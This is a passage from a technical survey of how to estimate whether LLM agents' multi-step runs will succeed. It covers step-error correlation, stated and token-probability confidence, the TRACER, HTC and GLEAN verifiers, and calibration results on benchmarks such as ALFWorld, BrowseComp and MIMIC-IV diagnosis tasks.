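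Let $Y_t$ be 1 if step $t$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $p_t$ be the probability that it succeeds. The standard deviation of $Y_t$ is $s_t = \sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)}$, which is 0.3 for a step at 0.9. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, then

$$P(\text{both steps succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2.$$

Two steps at 0.9 with a correlation of 0.5 both succeed with probability $0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.855$. With only two steps this good, the error can't be large, because the true value must lie between 0.8 and 0.9. With twenty steps at 0.95, the true value can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.95. It is 0 if exactly one step fails in every run, and 0.95 if all twenty fail whenever one does. The step scores are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those scores can give the right probability for both.

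Multiplication does give the right answer if each factor is conditional on success so far:

$$P(\text{all steps succeed}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(Y_t = 1 \mid Y_1 = \cdots = Y_{t-1} = 1).$$

In the example with correlation 0.5, the second factor is 0.95 instead of 0.9, so the product is $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$. When the coin flip makes both steps right or both wrong, the factors are 1/2 and 1.

Lin and colleagues also derive how far a conditional factor $q_k$ lies from the plain success rate $p_k$. If $R_{k-1}$ is the probability that the first $k-1$ steps all succeed, and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between success at step $k$ and an error-free run up to that point, then

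$$q_k = p_k + \rho_k\, s_k\, \sqrt{\frac{1}{R_{k-1}} - 1}.$$

The last factor grows as error-free runs become rarer. With $p_k = 0.95$ and a correlation of only 0.1, the gap is 0.007 when 90% of runs are still error-free and 0.033 when only 30% are. These gaps add up over the steps, so a weak dependence that hardly matters in a short run can matter a lot in a long one.

When early errors tend to cause later ones, step errors are positively correlated, and multiplying accurate success rates for each step underestimates the chance that every step is right. In practice, multiplying stated confidences often overestimates that chance, because the individual confidences are too high. Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions and multiplied its stated confidences. The calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one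 condition with measurable dependence, overconfidence shifted the product by 0.47 and dependence shifted it by 0.05. Because unrelated questions leave little room for dependence, this comparison doesn't carry over to an agent whose every step builds on the previous one.

One experiment measured dependence between an agent's steps in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cleaning an apple and putting it in the fridge. ALFWorld's built-in planner computes the remaining steps to the goal, and a step counted as right if it didn't make that plan longer. An agent based on Qwen3.5-9B played 134 games about four times each, with a limit of 50 steps. Repeating the games made it possible to separate real dependence between steps from the effect of hard games, which produce more errors at every step.

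For Qwen, the correlation within games between getting a step right and having made no errors so far was 0.035, barely distinguishable from zero. It rose to 0.40 when a step had to make progress to count as right. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation rose from 0.021, which could be zero, to 0.27. Even when steps didn't have to make progress, the product was clearly too low for Qwen. It was 49% after 20 steps, when 62% of runs were still free of errors, and 14% after 50 steps, when 27% were. Part of this gap comes from differences in difficulty between games, since the correlation across all runs was 0.079, about twice the correlation within games.

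### Errors that an agent can undo

All of this assumes that one failed step fails the run. Many agents can recover from a mistake, and for them even the exact chain of conditional probabilities gives the chance of a run without errors, not the chance of a correct answer. The chain gives the chance of a correct answer only if a failed step is defined as one after which the run can't reach a correct answer, and nobody can observe that at the time.

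In the ALFWorld runs with an error, Qwen's first wrong step came on average about a third of the way through, and Llama's about a fifth. Both models stated a confidence of around 0.85 in that step. The agent later recovered in roughly 60% of these runs, meaning that the remaining plan returned to its earlier length. Yet only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error succeeded, and 8% of Llama's. Lin and colleagues blame the steps spent on repairs, which left too few to finish the task.

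The totals imply that about 78% of Qwen's runs without an error succeeded. In ALFWorld, one wrong step therefore nearly always makes a run fail, as the product assumes, although harder games probably also explain some of the difference in success rates between runs with and without errors. The product's other assumption, that a run without errors succeeds, holds less well. About a fifth of these runs failed, because an agent can avoid every step backwards and still not reach the goal in time. With a looser step limit, agents would presumably recover from errors more often, which would make the product less accurate.

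### Stated confidence against a count of the steps

A confidence signal that a hospital pays for should at least predict success better than the number of steps taken so far. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step to estimate the probability that the task would succeed. They compared these estimates with the predictions of a simple model that used only the step number. The AUROC figures pool all steps from all runs.

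| Agent and task | Stated probability of success | Product of step confidences | Step number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, the stated probability had an advantage over the step number, but it was too small to establish with 300 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same questions in fewer steps, and its step number ranked runs no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.495. Both confidence signals ranked them better. On ALFWorld, the step number was clearly better than the stated probability, because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue until the limit. For Qwen, the product ranked runs about as well as the step number. The product falls with every step, so it partly reflects the number of steps.

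Llama's 0.293 is worse than guessing because its confidence tended to be higher on runs that failed. Its stated probability of success exceeded the actual success rate by 0.30 in the first ten steps and by 0.83 in the last ten. By then most of the runs still going were failing, but the agent remained confident.

The other agents showed a similar drift. On HotpotQA, Qwen's estimates were 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Pooling all steps gives an ECE of 0.125, which suggests a moderate error throughout and hides the change of direction. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend measuring calibration against the final outcome separately at each checkpoint, and reporting whether the estimates are too high or too low. Adjusting all steps with a single correction curve reduced the pooled ECE to 0.028, but the late estimates stayed almost as overconfident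 as before.

A hospital that decides whether to defer to a person after the agent has answered can use the length of the run as evidence. On HotpotQA, 77% of the runs that took three steps ended in a correct answer, compared with 13% of those that reached the limit of six. A monitor can't use the total length while a run is in progress, because it isn't yet known.

### Scoring a run by its worst moments

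Customer-service agents often fail because of one bad stretch, for example when they repeat themselves or misread what a tool returned, while the rest of the conversation looks fine. An average over the whole run dilutes such a stretch. TRACER, which Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, developed for conversations between an agent, its tools and a user, looks only at the worst steps. It uses four signs of trouble:

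- $U_t$ is the average negative log-probability of the content words in a message. It leaves out function words, numbers and words that were easy to predict.
- $D_{\text{rep}}$ measures repetition. It multiplies the similarity in meaning between a message and the agent's recent messages by the share of words they have in common, so that listing several different flights in the same format doesn't look like a loop.
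- $D_{\text{tool}}$ is the difference in meaning between a tool call and its result.
- $D_{\text{user}}$ is the difference in meaning between the agent's message and the user's reply.

The risk of a step is the largest of these after weighting:

$$r_t = \max(U_t,\ \alpha D_{\text{rep}},\ \beta D_{\text{tool}},\ \gamma D_{\text{user}}).$$

Signs that don't apply to a step count as zero. The score for the run mixes a worst-tail average with the single worst step:

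$$(1-w)\cdot\text{mean of the highest } K \text{ values of } r_t \;+\; w\cdot\max_t r_t.$$

These values are risks, so the worst steps have the highest values. TRACER is less of a fixed rule than the other five because its weights, the size of the tail and $w$ all need tuning on labelled runs.

Tayebati and colleagues tested the method on τ²-bench with three models and three kinds of task. Its AUROC for predicting failure ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 across the nine combinations. In each combination it beat the best of four other methods, and those best scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.69.

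This gain seems to come more from the choice of signs than from taking their maximum. When Tayebati and colleagues added up the four signs instead of taking the largest, AUROC fell in all nine combinations, but by 0.03 or less in eight of them. Differences of that size are well within the margin of error that Bouchard and Chauhan found on the same benchmark. The sum still beat the other methods in eight of the nine combinations. Multiplying the signs usually worked worse.

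TRACER also flagged failures early. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it flagged 97% of the failed retail conversations in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 66% for semantic entropy. These figures count only failed conversations, and a threshold that flagged every conversation at the first message would reach 100%. The figures therefore mean little without the share of successful conversations that TRACER flagged by the same point.

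### The agent's confidence at the last step

If the numbers to combine are the agent's own stated confidences, looking for the worst moment works poorly. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues compared the last, mean and minimum confidence on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with 140 tasks each. For a standard agent without any self-checking, they found:

| Benchmark | Measure | Last step | Mean | Minimum |
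|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | AUROC | 0.913 | 0.783 | 0.667 |
| ALFWorld | ECE | 0.306 | 0.286 | 0.255 |
| WebShop | AUROC | 0.863 | 0.758 | 0.608 |
| WebShop | ECE | 0.335 | 0.342 | 0.329 |

Across seven agent designs on both benchmarks, the last step's score ranked the runs best in all 14 cases, and the minimum score ranked them worst. The minimum still had the lowest calibration error in 9 of the 14. One would expect this from overconfident agents, because taking the lowest of many inflated scores brings the estimate closer to the true success rate, but it doesn't help identify which runs failed.

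The 0.913 on ALFWorld is much higher than the 0.533 and 0.293 that Lin and colleagues found there, but the figures come from different models and measure different things. Lin and colleagues pooled the estimates from every step of the run, whereas the 0.913 uses one number per run, taken once the agent had seen everything.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the signal develops between the start and that moment. The study ran five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on questions that require long research. The questions in BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh, are about facts that are hard to find on the web, and those in Humanity's Last Exam are expert-level. The agents could search the web and read pages, with up to 80 tool calls, and attempted each question eight times. At each step, Li and colleagues recorded a stated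 confidence from 0 to 100 and four measures based on token probabilities. To compare runs of different lengths, they divided each run of at least 11 steps into tenths.

At the end of a run, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. No signal exceeded 0.60 halfway through the run or reached 0.70 at the 90% point. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62, and classifiers that combined all five signals did no better than stated confidence alone at any point.

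Among rules that combine scores across the whole run, the mean confidence had an AUROC of about 0.71 on average and the minimum about 0.69, but the maximum reached 0.82. A run may be as good as its best step rather than its worst, because in a search, nine failed queries do no harm if the tenth finds the page.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signals to path switching, in which the agent abandons one line of search for another. In one of their examples, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 over four searches as it tried different combinations of the clues. Confidence rose to 95 after the last combination led to the right person, so the early scores were for searches that the agent had abandoned.

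Li and colleagues detected switches by looking for phrases such as "let me try a different approach", which found about three quarters of the switches that human readers marked, with almost no false alarms. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 up to the step before the last switch and was 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. Hard questions cause more switching and could also make confidence less reliable, so the researchers repeated the analysis for one model within groups of questions of similar difficulty. In each group, AUROC rose from about 0.5 before the last switch to between 0.74 and 0.82 after it.

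This supports their explanation but doesn't establish it. Steps after the last switch also come later in the run, when the agent has read more, and confidence might improve for that reason alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, only 37% of runs contained a detected switch, yet early signals were weak there too.

The wording of the question may also have contributed. During the run, the agent rated how likely its next action was to find relevant information, not how likely its final answer was to be right. Li and colleagues tried two other prompts with one model and saw the same late jump with both. But these prompts had the agent rate its chance of success on the current path, so they too left out the possibility that it would switch to a better one.

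Signals during the run were stronger on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Halfway through, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested. An agent that has deleted a file or changed a program can't simply start on another path, and only half of the runs contained a switch. Differences in task difficulty may explain part of the stronger signal, as they did in the coding runs that Srinivasan and colleagues analysed.

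In the middle of research runs, a second model did somewhat better than the agent's own confidence. GLM-5.1 read unfinished BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7 and looked for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, GLM-5.1 had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence did much better, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for GLM-5.1.

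### What a good ranking leaves unsolved

Although the final confidence has an AUROC of 0.85, it is too high to use without adjustment. At completion the agents stated 65% confidence on average, but only about a third to a half of their answers were correct, depending on the benchmark, and the ECE was 0.34. Li and colleagues also measured the precision and recall of predicting failure whenever confidence is below a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged runs that failed, and recall is the share of failed runs that were flagged.

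| Point in the run | Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Halfway | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Completion | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Completion | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

On average 62% of runs failed, so flagging runs at random would have a precision of 0.62. Thresholds applied halfway through a run barely improve on that. At completion, nearly all flagged runs are wrong, so the flags are useful for deciding what to redo. They are less useful for deciding what to accept. These averages imply that a threshold of 0.9 accepts roughly 46% of answers, about 32% of them wrong, and that a threshold of 0.8 accepts about 70%, nearly half of them wrong.

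Li and colleagues then compared two ways of acting on low confidence. In the method of Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, the agent reconsiders a step when its confidence in it is below 0.8, and may choose a different action. In BrowseConf-Neg, the agent first finishes its answer. If its final confidence is below 0.9, it is told that the answer was probably wrong and starts again, for up to ten attempts. With two models on all three benchmarks, restarting gave higher accuracy for a comparable number of steps, and accuracy kept rising with each further attempt.

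In separate tests by Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, having the agent reconsider during the run raised its success rate from 64% to 74% on ALFWorld and from 29% to 43% on WebShop. But reconsidering also raised the agent's confidence more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, because the agent was often confident from the start in successful runs and sometimes convinced itself that a bad plan was good. A confidence threshold is therefore less reliable after the agent reconsiders.

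Restarting suits web research because reading a page changes nothing, whereas an agent that has sent an email can't take it back by starting over. Srinivasan and colleagues found that coding agents did better if they continued than if they restarted, but those restarts interrupted unfinished attempts on the basis of early signals. BrowseConf-Neg restarts only after the agent has given an answer and a final confidence, so the two results don't contradict each other.

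Where extra runs are practical, one can also compare their answers. Li and colleagues computed ten agreement measures over eight runs per question for two of the models. On both web-browsing benchmarks, the final confidence of a single run predicted correctness better than all ten measures. On Humanity's Last Exam, a version of semantic entropy did better than confidence for both models. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tool-use tasks, agreement between runs was often the strongest kind of signal, so the advantage of stated confidence may be specific to web research.

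### Where earlier steps help

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, found that intermediate steps do carry information, in a simpler setting. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions after writing out their reasoning, without tools. STEP cuts the reasoning off after each step, adds the words "Final Answer:" and reads the probability of each option. If $q_t$ is the probability of the option that the model eventually chose, one can average $q_t$ over the steps or give later steps more weight:

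$$\frac{\sum_t w_t\, q_t}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = e^{\beta t/T}.$$

With $\beta = 0$ all steps count equally. On four sets of questions, this plain average had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.92. Token-probability measures computed over the whole response, such as its perplexity, reached only 0.48 to 0.59. Giving later steps more weight produced a higher AUROC than the plain average in every case, but by at most 0.008.

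These results are weaker evidence for using early steps than they appear. Beating the token-probability measures doesn't show that the earlier values of $q_t$ add anything to the last one, because those measures score the wording of the response and none of them is the last value of $q_t$. When Yu and colleagues varied $\beta$ for the Llama model, AUROC rose until $\beta$ was between 5 and 10 and then stayed level. In a response with five steps, $\beta = 10$ puts about 86% of the weight on the last one, so ignoring most of the earlier reasoning didn't lower AUROC, but giving the early steps more weight did.

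Still, even the plain average ranked answers well, unlike the average confidence in the research runs. This may be entirely because short reasoning without tools gives the model less opportunity to change direction. The two methods also measure different things. STEP scores each step after the final answer is known, based on how strongly the reasoning up to that point supported that answer, while the research agents stated their confidence at each step in whatever they were pursuing at the time.

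A verifier that runs after the agent has answered, such as GLEAN, can also look back at earlier steps, as STEP does. In the headmaster example, it could check whether the results of the first search support this particular person, instead of relying on the score of 70 that the agent gave to a query it soon dropped.

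## Learning a calibrated probability from the whole trajectory

A fixed rule produces a score, but a hospital needs a probability. It can learn to convert the score into a probability if it knows whether the answers from some past trajectories were correct. The usual method, which E-valuator's classifiers also follow, reduces each trajectory to a few numbers called features, such as the confidence at the last step or the number of steps. It then fits a small model that predicts from these features whether the answer is correct.

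The small model is usually a logistic regression. It takes a weighted sum of the features $x_1, \ldots, x_d$ and treats the result as log-odds:

$$\hat p = \sigma(w_1 x_1 + \cdots + w_d x_d + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

Fitting sets the weights and the intercept $b$ so that the probabilities match the labelled outcomes as closely as possible. Changing $b$ raises or lowers all the probabilities together.

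Labels are scarce because each one requires a complete run and a check of its answer, so small models suit this task. A neural network that takes the raw sequence of token probabilities as input has thousands of parameters and can easily fit noise in a few hundred labelled runs. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, bound how much worse a linear model can do on new trajectories than on the labelled ones. With $d$ features, $n$ labelled trajectories and a cap on the total size of the weights, the bound's main term is proportional to $\sqrt{2\log(2d)/n}$. Going from 48 features to 480 raises this term by only 23%, but halving it takes four times as many labels.

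They also compared their linear model with five others that were more flexible, including two neural networks that read the raw sequences. The comparison used 100 to 400 trajectories from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The linear model had the lowest average error, and its results varied much less from one sample to another.

### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

The method that Zhang, Xiong and Wu propose, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), computes 48 features from the token probabilities of the whole run:

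| Family | Number | What the features measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | How confidence changes within and between steps, such as the average change and the largest drop |
| Position | 14 | Confidence, spread and skewness in the first step and in the last |
| Stability | 10 | The average of such measures over all steps, and how much they vary |
| Structure | 5 | The number of steps and the number of tokens per step |

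Some of the 48 features are redundant. "Spread" and "volatility" are the same quantity under the paper's definitions, so four features duplicate others. Two more are the last step's confidence minus the first's. The entropy features partly measure the length of a step, because HTC computes entropy over the step's tokens, and this equals $\log n$ when all $n$ tokens are equally confident.

Overlapping features can make the fitted weights unstable, so HTC adds a penalty on large weights (regularisation). One version penalises the squares of the weights and keeps all 48 features. The other penalises their absolute values, which sets many weights to zero. This sparse version kept about 8 features on Humanity's Last Exam and about 23 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The number kept on Humanity's Last Exam varied considerably between repeated fits, so the selected features are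 limited evidence of which ones matter.

### Why calibration can improve while ranking barely changes

On Humanity's Last Exam, HTC reduced the calibration error from 0.656 to 0.031. Its ranking was only slightly better than that of stated confidence:

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
| Token probability, last step | 0.686 | 0.561 | 0.604 |
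| Same, after temperature scaling | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| HTC, sparse version | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |
| HTC, sparse version trained on MMLU-Pro | 0.504 | 0.349 | 0.645 |

The figures for stated confidence fit an agent that claims about 76% confidence on average and answers about 10% of the questions correctly. Subtracting about 3.35 from the log-odds of every forecast removes most of that error. Stated confidences of 0.60, 0.76 and 0.90 then become 0.05, 0.10 and 0.24. The forecasts stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, make the general point that any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves AUROC the same, so it can't be used to tell well-scaled probabilities from inflated ones.

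If accuracy is about 10%, a constant forecast of 10% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.09, about the same as HTC's. The large improvement in calibration therefore comes mostly from learning how rarely the agent is right.

Temperature scaling did much worse because it divides the log-odds by a constant and has no intercept. It can move a forecast above 50% closer to 50%, but never below it. With an accuracy of 10% and every forecast above 50%, the ECE can't fall below 0.40 at any temperature. A fairer baseline would have been a logistic regression on the last step's confidence alone, with an intercept.

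The last row of the table shows the same effect in reverse. HTC trained on MMLU-Pro ranked the answers to Humanity's Last Exam as well as HTC trained on the exam itself, but its probabilities were far too high, presumably because agents answer many more MMLU-Pro questions correctly. A hospital that adopts a calibrator trained elsewhere can expect a similar error. It can correct the average probability with local labels, and 100 are enough to estimate base accuracy with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

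Zhang, Xiong and Wu also trained one calibrator on seven benchmarks and applied it to the 165 validation tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. This calibrator's ECE was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for one trained on GAIA itself. However, the calibrator trained on GAIA had a better AUROC (0.686 against 0.647) and Brier score (0.233 against 0.245).

On the seven benchmarks pooled, the AUROC was 0.843 with all 48 features and 0.783 with the five structure features alone. Within individual benchmarks, the sparse version averaged only 0.72. Much of the pooled figure probably comes from identifying which benchmark a run belongs to, since some benchmarks are far harder than others and step counts differ between them.

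In an independent test, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, applied HTC to three small coding models on shell, database and Python tasks. HTC's AUROC ranged from 0.575 to 0.800 and was higher than that of a recalibrated average token probability in all nine model-task combinations. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on shell tasks, this baseline was almost perfectly calibrated (ECE 0.006) but ranked runs slightly worse than chance (AUROC 0.482).

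Their own method takes the same approach with different features. It averages the model's internal activations at the points where the model chooses an action, compresses them to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression. It ranked runs better than HTC in eight of the nine combinations, with an AUROC between 0.650 and 0.842. It requires access to the model's activations, whereas HTC needs only token probabilities.

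### How GLEAN turns guideline checks into a probability

HTC's features describe how confidently the agent wrote, whereas GLEAN's describe how well each step agrees with medical guidelines. It needs no access to the agent's internals, because its numbers come from a separate reading of the trajectory. GLEAN works in five stages:

1. GPT-4o extracts the main diagnosis from the agent's answer. GLEAN then searches the titles of a public guideline collection for matching keywords, breaks ties by similarity in meaning, and keeps the best one or three guidelines.
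2. For each step $t$ and guideline $g$, a judge model reads the earlier steps, the current step and the guideline. It replies YES or NO to the question of whether the step is appropriate and consistent with the guideline. The rating $s_{t,g}$ is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of both replies.
3. GLEAN keeps the minimum and the average of each step's ratings.
4. It converts both to log-odds and adds them up over the steps, halving the weight with each step back from the end.
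5. A logistic regression fitted to 100 labelled trajectories turns the two totals into a probability.

The prompt tells the judge to be strict, to answer NO if a step is premature, contradicts key facts or skips a required check, and not to assess the diagnosis as a whole. The experiments used the same model as judge and agent. The simple rules take the minimum over steps, but this method takes it over the guidelines within each step, so one badly rated step doesn't decide the result.

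The total for either the minimum or the average rating $s_t$ is

$$S_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta^{\,T-t} \log\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}, \qquad \beta = 0.5.$$

A rating of 0.5 adds nothing, a higher one adds support, and a lower one subtracts it. The method uses the log-odds of the rating in place of the log likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. The two differ because a rating measures how well the step fits the guideline, and estimating how strongly that fit predicts a correct diagnosis requires labelled outcomes.

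Suppose the agent diagnoses diverticulitis after three steps, and the judge rates each step against three guidelines. With made-up ratings, the calculation is:

| Step | Ratings | Log-odds of minimum | Log-odds of average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Physical examination | 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | −0.85 | −0.41 | 0.5 |
| CT scan | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 1.73 | 2.20 | 1 |
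| Weighted total | | 1.41 | 2.21 | |

If the fitted weights are 0.8 for the first total and 0.3 for the second, with an intercept of −0.5, the log-odds are $0.8 \times 1.41 + 0.3 \times 2.21 - 0.5 = 1.29$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.78.

With only 100 labels, many other weights would fit almost as well. GLEAN therefore uses Bayesian logistic regression, which starts from a prior that favours small weights and draws 2,000 plausible sets of weights given the labels. Each set gives a probability, and the final estimate is their average. If three of the draws gave log-odds of 0.3, 1.3 and 2.3, their probabilities would average 0.76, while the middle draw alone would give 0.79. Uncertainty about the weights pulls the estimate towards 50%.

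### How much the last steps count

With a discount of $\beta = 0.5$, the weights going back from the last step are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. In a long trajectory they add up to almost 2, and the last two steps account for 1.5 of that, or three quarters. In the three-step example, the last two steps have 86% of the total weight. In general, the last $k$ of $T$ steps have a share of $(1-\beta^k)/(1-\beta^T)$.

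Zhang and colleagues introduced the discount because early steps rest on little information and their ratings are noisy. The discount also limits double counting, since one favourable scan can raise several later ratings. A discount of 0.5 reduces the combined weight of ten such ratings from ten times that of one undiscounted rating to less than twice.

To test the discount, they varied $\beta$ for both agents, one built on Qwen2.5-7B and the other on Qwen3-30B:

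| $\beta$ | Share of last two steps in a five-step run | AUROC, 7B agent | AUROC, 30B agent | ECE, 7B agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.899 | 0.936 | 0.064 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 0.914 | 0.939 | 0.042 |
| 0.7 | 61% | 0.915 | 0.933 | 0.035 |
| 0.9 | 46% | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.031 |

With $\beta = 0.1$ the method uses little more than the last step, but AUROC is at most 0.016 below the best value, so most of the ranking comes from the final rating. Similarly, the agent's last stated confidence was the best single signal in web research, and Yu and colleagues found that later steps of plain reasoning were more informative than earlier ones. GLEAN's final rating can still reflect the earlier steps, because the judge has read them. Giving the earlier ratings more weight mainly improved calibration, and the 30B agent also had its lowest ECE at $\beta = 0.9$.

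### The two assumptions behind the linear fit

A straight line in log-odds is a very simple model, and it gives accurate probabilities only if two assumptions roughly hold. The first is sufficiency, meaning that the total $S_t$ keeps nearly all the information in the trajectory about whether the answer is correct:

$$P(Z=1 \mid \tau_{1:t}) \approx P(Z=1 \mid S_t).$$

Two patients with the same total should then have about the same chance of a correct diagnosis, whatever else their records contain. The second is near-linearity, meaning that each additional unit of $S_t$ raises the log-odds by about the same amount:

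$$\log\frac{P(Z=1 \mid S_t)}{P(Z=0 \mid S_t)} \approx a S_t + c, \qquad a > 0.$$

Zhang and colleagues checked both on 5,000 prefixes from the 30B agent's runs, using one guideline and no discount. Totals for prefixes of correct and wrong runs differed significantly ($p < 0.001$). A straight line fitted the log-odds of being correct with an $R^2$ of 0.943, where 1 is a perfect fit, and $R^2$ stayed between 0.94 and 0.95 with discounting. When the judge had no guideline, the totals didn't differ significantly and the linear trend was weak.

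An $R^2$ of 0.943 is good evidence that the log-odds are nearly linear in the total. But estimating the log-odds requires grouping prefixes with similar totals, which averages away most of the uncertainty about individual patients, so the figure doesn't mean that the total explains 94% of the variation in outcomes.

The evidence for sufficiency is weaker. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiency requires more than a clear difference between correct and wrong runs. In their experiments, using three guidelines instead of one raised the 7B agent's AUROC from 0.857 to 0.914, so the total from a single guideline must have left out useful information. To address this gap, GLEAN can collect more evidence in uncertain cases.

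They also derive a bound on the expected squared difference between the estimate and the true probability. It has one term for each of the two assumptions and a third for the limited number of labels $M$. Ignoring the confidence level, the third term is of order $\sqrt{(D \log M)/M}$, where $D$ measures the flexibility of the model. For a line with two parameters and 100 labels, this square root is about 0.3 before it is multiplied by its constant. Always forecasting 50% has a squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound guarantees nothing useful at this sample size. The bound explains why simpler models need fewer labels, but only the experiments support using 100.

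### How well GLEAN works

The experiments used records of patients with diverticulitis, cholecystitis or pancreatitis from MIMIC-IV, a hospital database. Zhang and colleagues ran each agent several times per patient and evaluated 2,000 trajectories per model, half of them correct.

Adding GLEAN's parts one at a time, with one guideline and the 7B agent, shows where the improvement comes from:

| Verifier | AUROC | ECE |
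|---|---|---|
| Judge sees the case and the answer | 0.650 | 0.372 |
| Judge also sees the agent's steps | 0.694 | 0.366 |
| Judge also sees a guideline | 0.794 | 0.261 |
| Judge rates each step, and the ratings are added up | 0.855 | 0.223 |
| Calibration on labelled trajectories | 0.857 | 0.036 |

The guideline improved the ranking most, and rating the steps separately helped second most. Calibration hardly changed the ranking but removed most of the calibration error, as with HTC.

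A second test varied the guideline's content. An empty placeholder gave an AUROC of 0.632, a short abstract 0.757 and the full text 0.857. The judge therefore benefits from the medical detail, not just from a stricter prompt. The ECE with the placeholder was still only 0.092, because the logistic regression can correct the average of a score even when the score is uninformative.

Among the statistics for combining three guidelines, the minimum provided nearly all the predictive power. Alone, it had an AUROC of 0.911 for the 7B agent and 0.939 for the 30B agent. Adding the average changed these by less than 0.003, and adding the maximum and standard deviation didn't help. The average alone did worse, at 0.887 and 0.903. A step's clear violation of one guideline seems to be more informative than its general agreement with the rest.

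The most direct test of the small-model argument compares GLEAN with an outcome reward model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same labelled trajectories to predict correctness. Across the three diseases and two agents, the reward model's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.83, while GLEAN's was 0.82 to 0.91 with one guideline and 0.89 to 0.98 with three. With so few labels, supplying medical knowledge as text and learning three parameters evidently worked better than adjusting a large network.

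GLEAN also uses fewer model calls than running the agent repeatedly. It averaged 4.7 calls per case with one guideline and 14.0 with three, compared with 78.3 for self-consistency over 16 runs. On diverticulitis with the 7B agent, self-consistency had a slightly higher AUROC than GLEAN with one guideline (0.901 against 0.892), but GLEAN with three guidelines reached 0.957.

Where repeated runs are practical, GLEAN can be used to choose among them. Picking the highest-rated of 16 runs raised the 7B agent's accuracy from 52% to 77% and the 30B agent's from 59% to 78%. Choosing by self-consistency gave 69% and 70%, respectively.

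**Using the verifier on another agent.** Zhang and colleagues also applied each verifier, meaning the judge and its fitted calibrator, to the other agent's trajectories:

| Verifier | Agent | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7B | 0.914 | 0.042 |
| 30B | 7B | 0.920 | 0.117 |
| 7B | 30B | 0.906 | 0.031 |
| 30B | 30B | 0.939 | 0.055 |

Each verifier also ranked the other agent's answers well, and the larger one ranked both agents' answers better. Calibration suffered only when the 30B verifier assessed the 7B agent. This test was easier than real use would be, because both sets of trajectories were half correct by design and so had the same overall accuracy. A difference in base accuracy is the likely reason HTC's probabilities failed on a new benchmark.

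The even split between correct and incorrect diagnoses also matters to a hospital that wants to use the probabilities directly. If its agent is right 80% of the time and nothing else differs, the odds of a correct diagnosis are four times those in the experiment, so a GLEAN estimate of 0.50 should be 0.80.

All of this evidence comes from one medical task with three abdominal diseases. The runs were short, averaging about five steps, and those that clinicians later reviewed had three to eight. Both models are small by current standards. Nobody has shown that 100 labels would be enough for runs of hundreds of steps, or that the judge's ratings would still be informative for a much stronger agent whose errors are subtler. GLEAN also depends on good guidelines, which are plentiful in medicine but not in every field.

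### Training the agent to forecast its own success

Instead of fitting a model to the agent's signals, one can train the agent to state better probabilities. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B. At every step the agent writes an action and its confidence $c$ that the whole attempt will succeed. Once the outcome $Z$ is known, reinforcement learning rewards each confidence with

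$$1 - (c - Z)^2.$$

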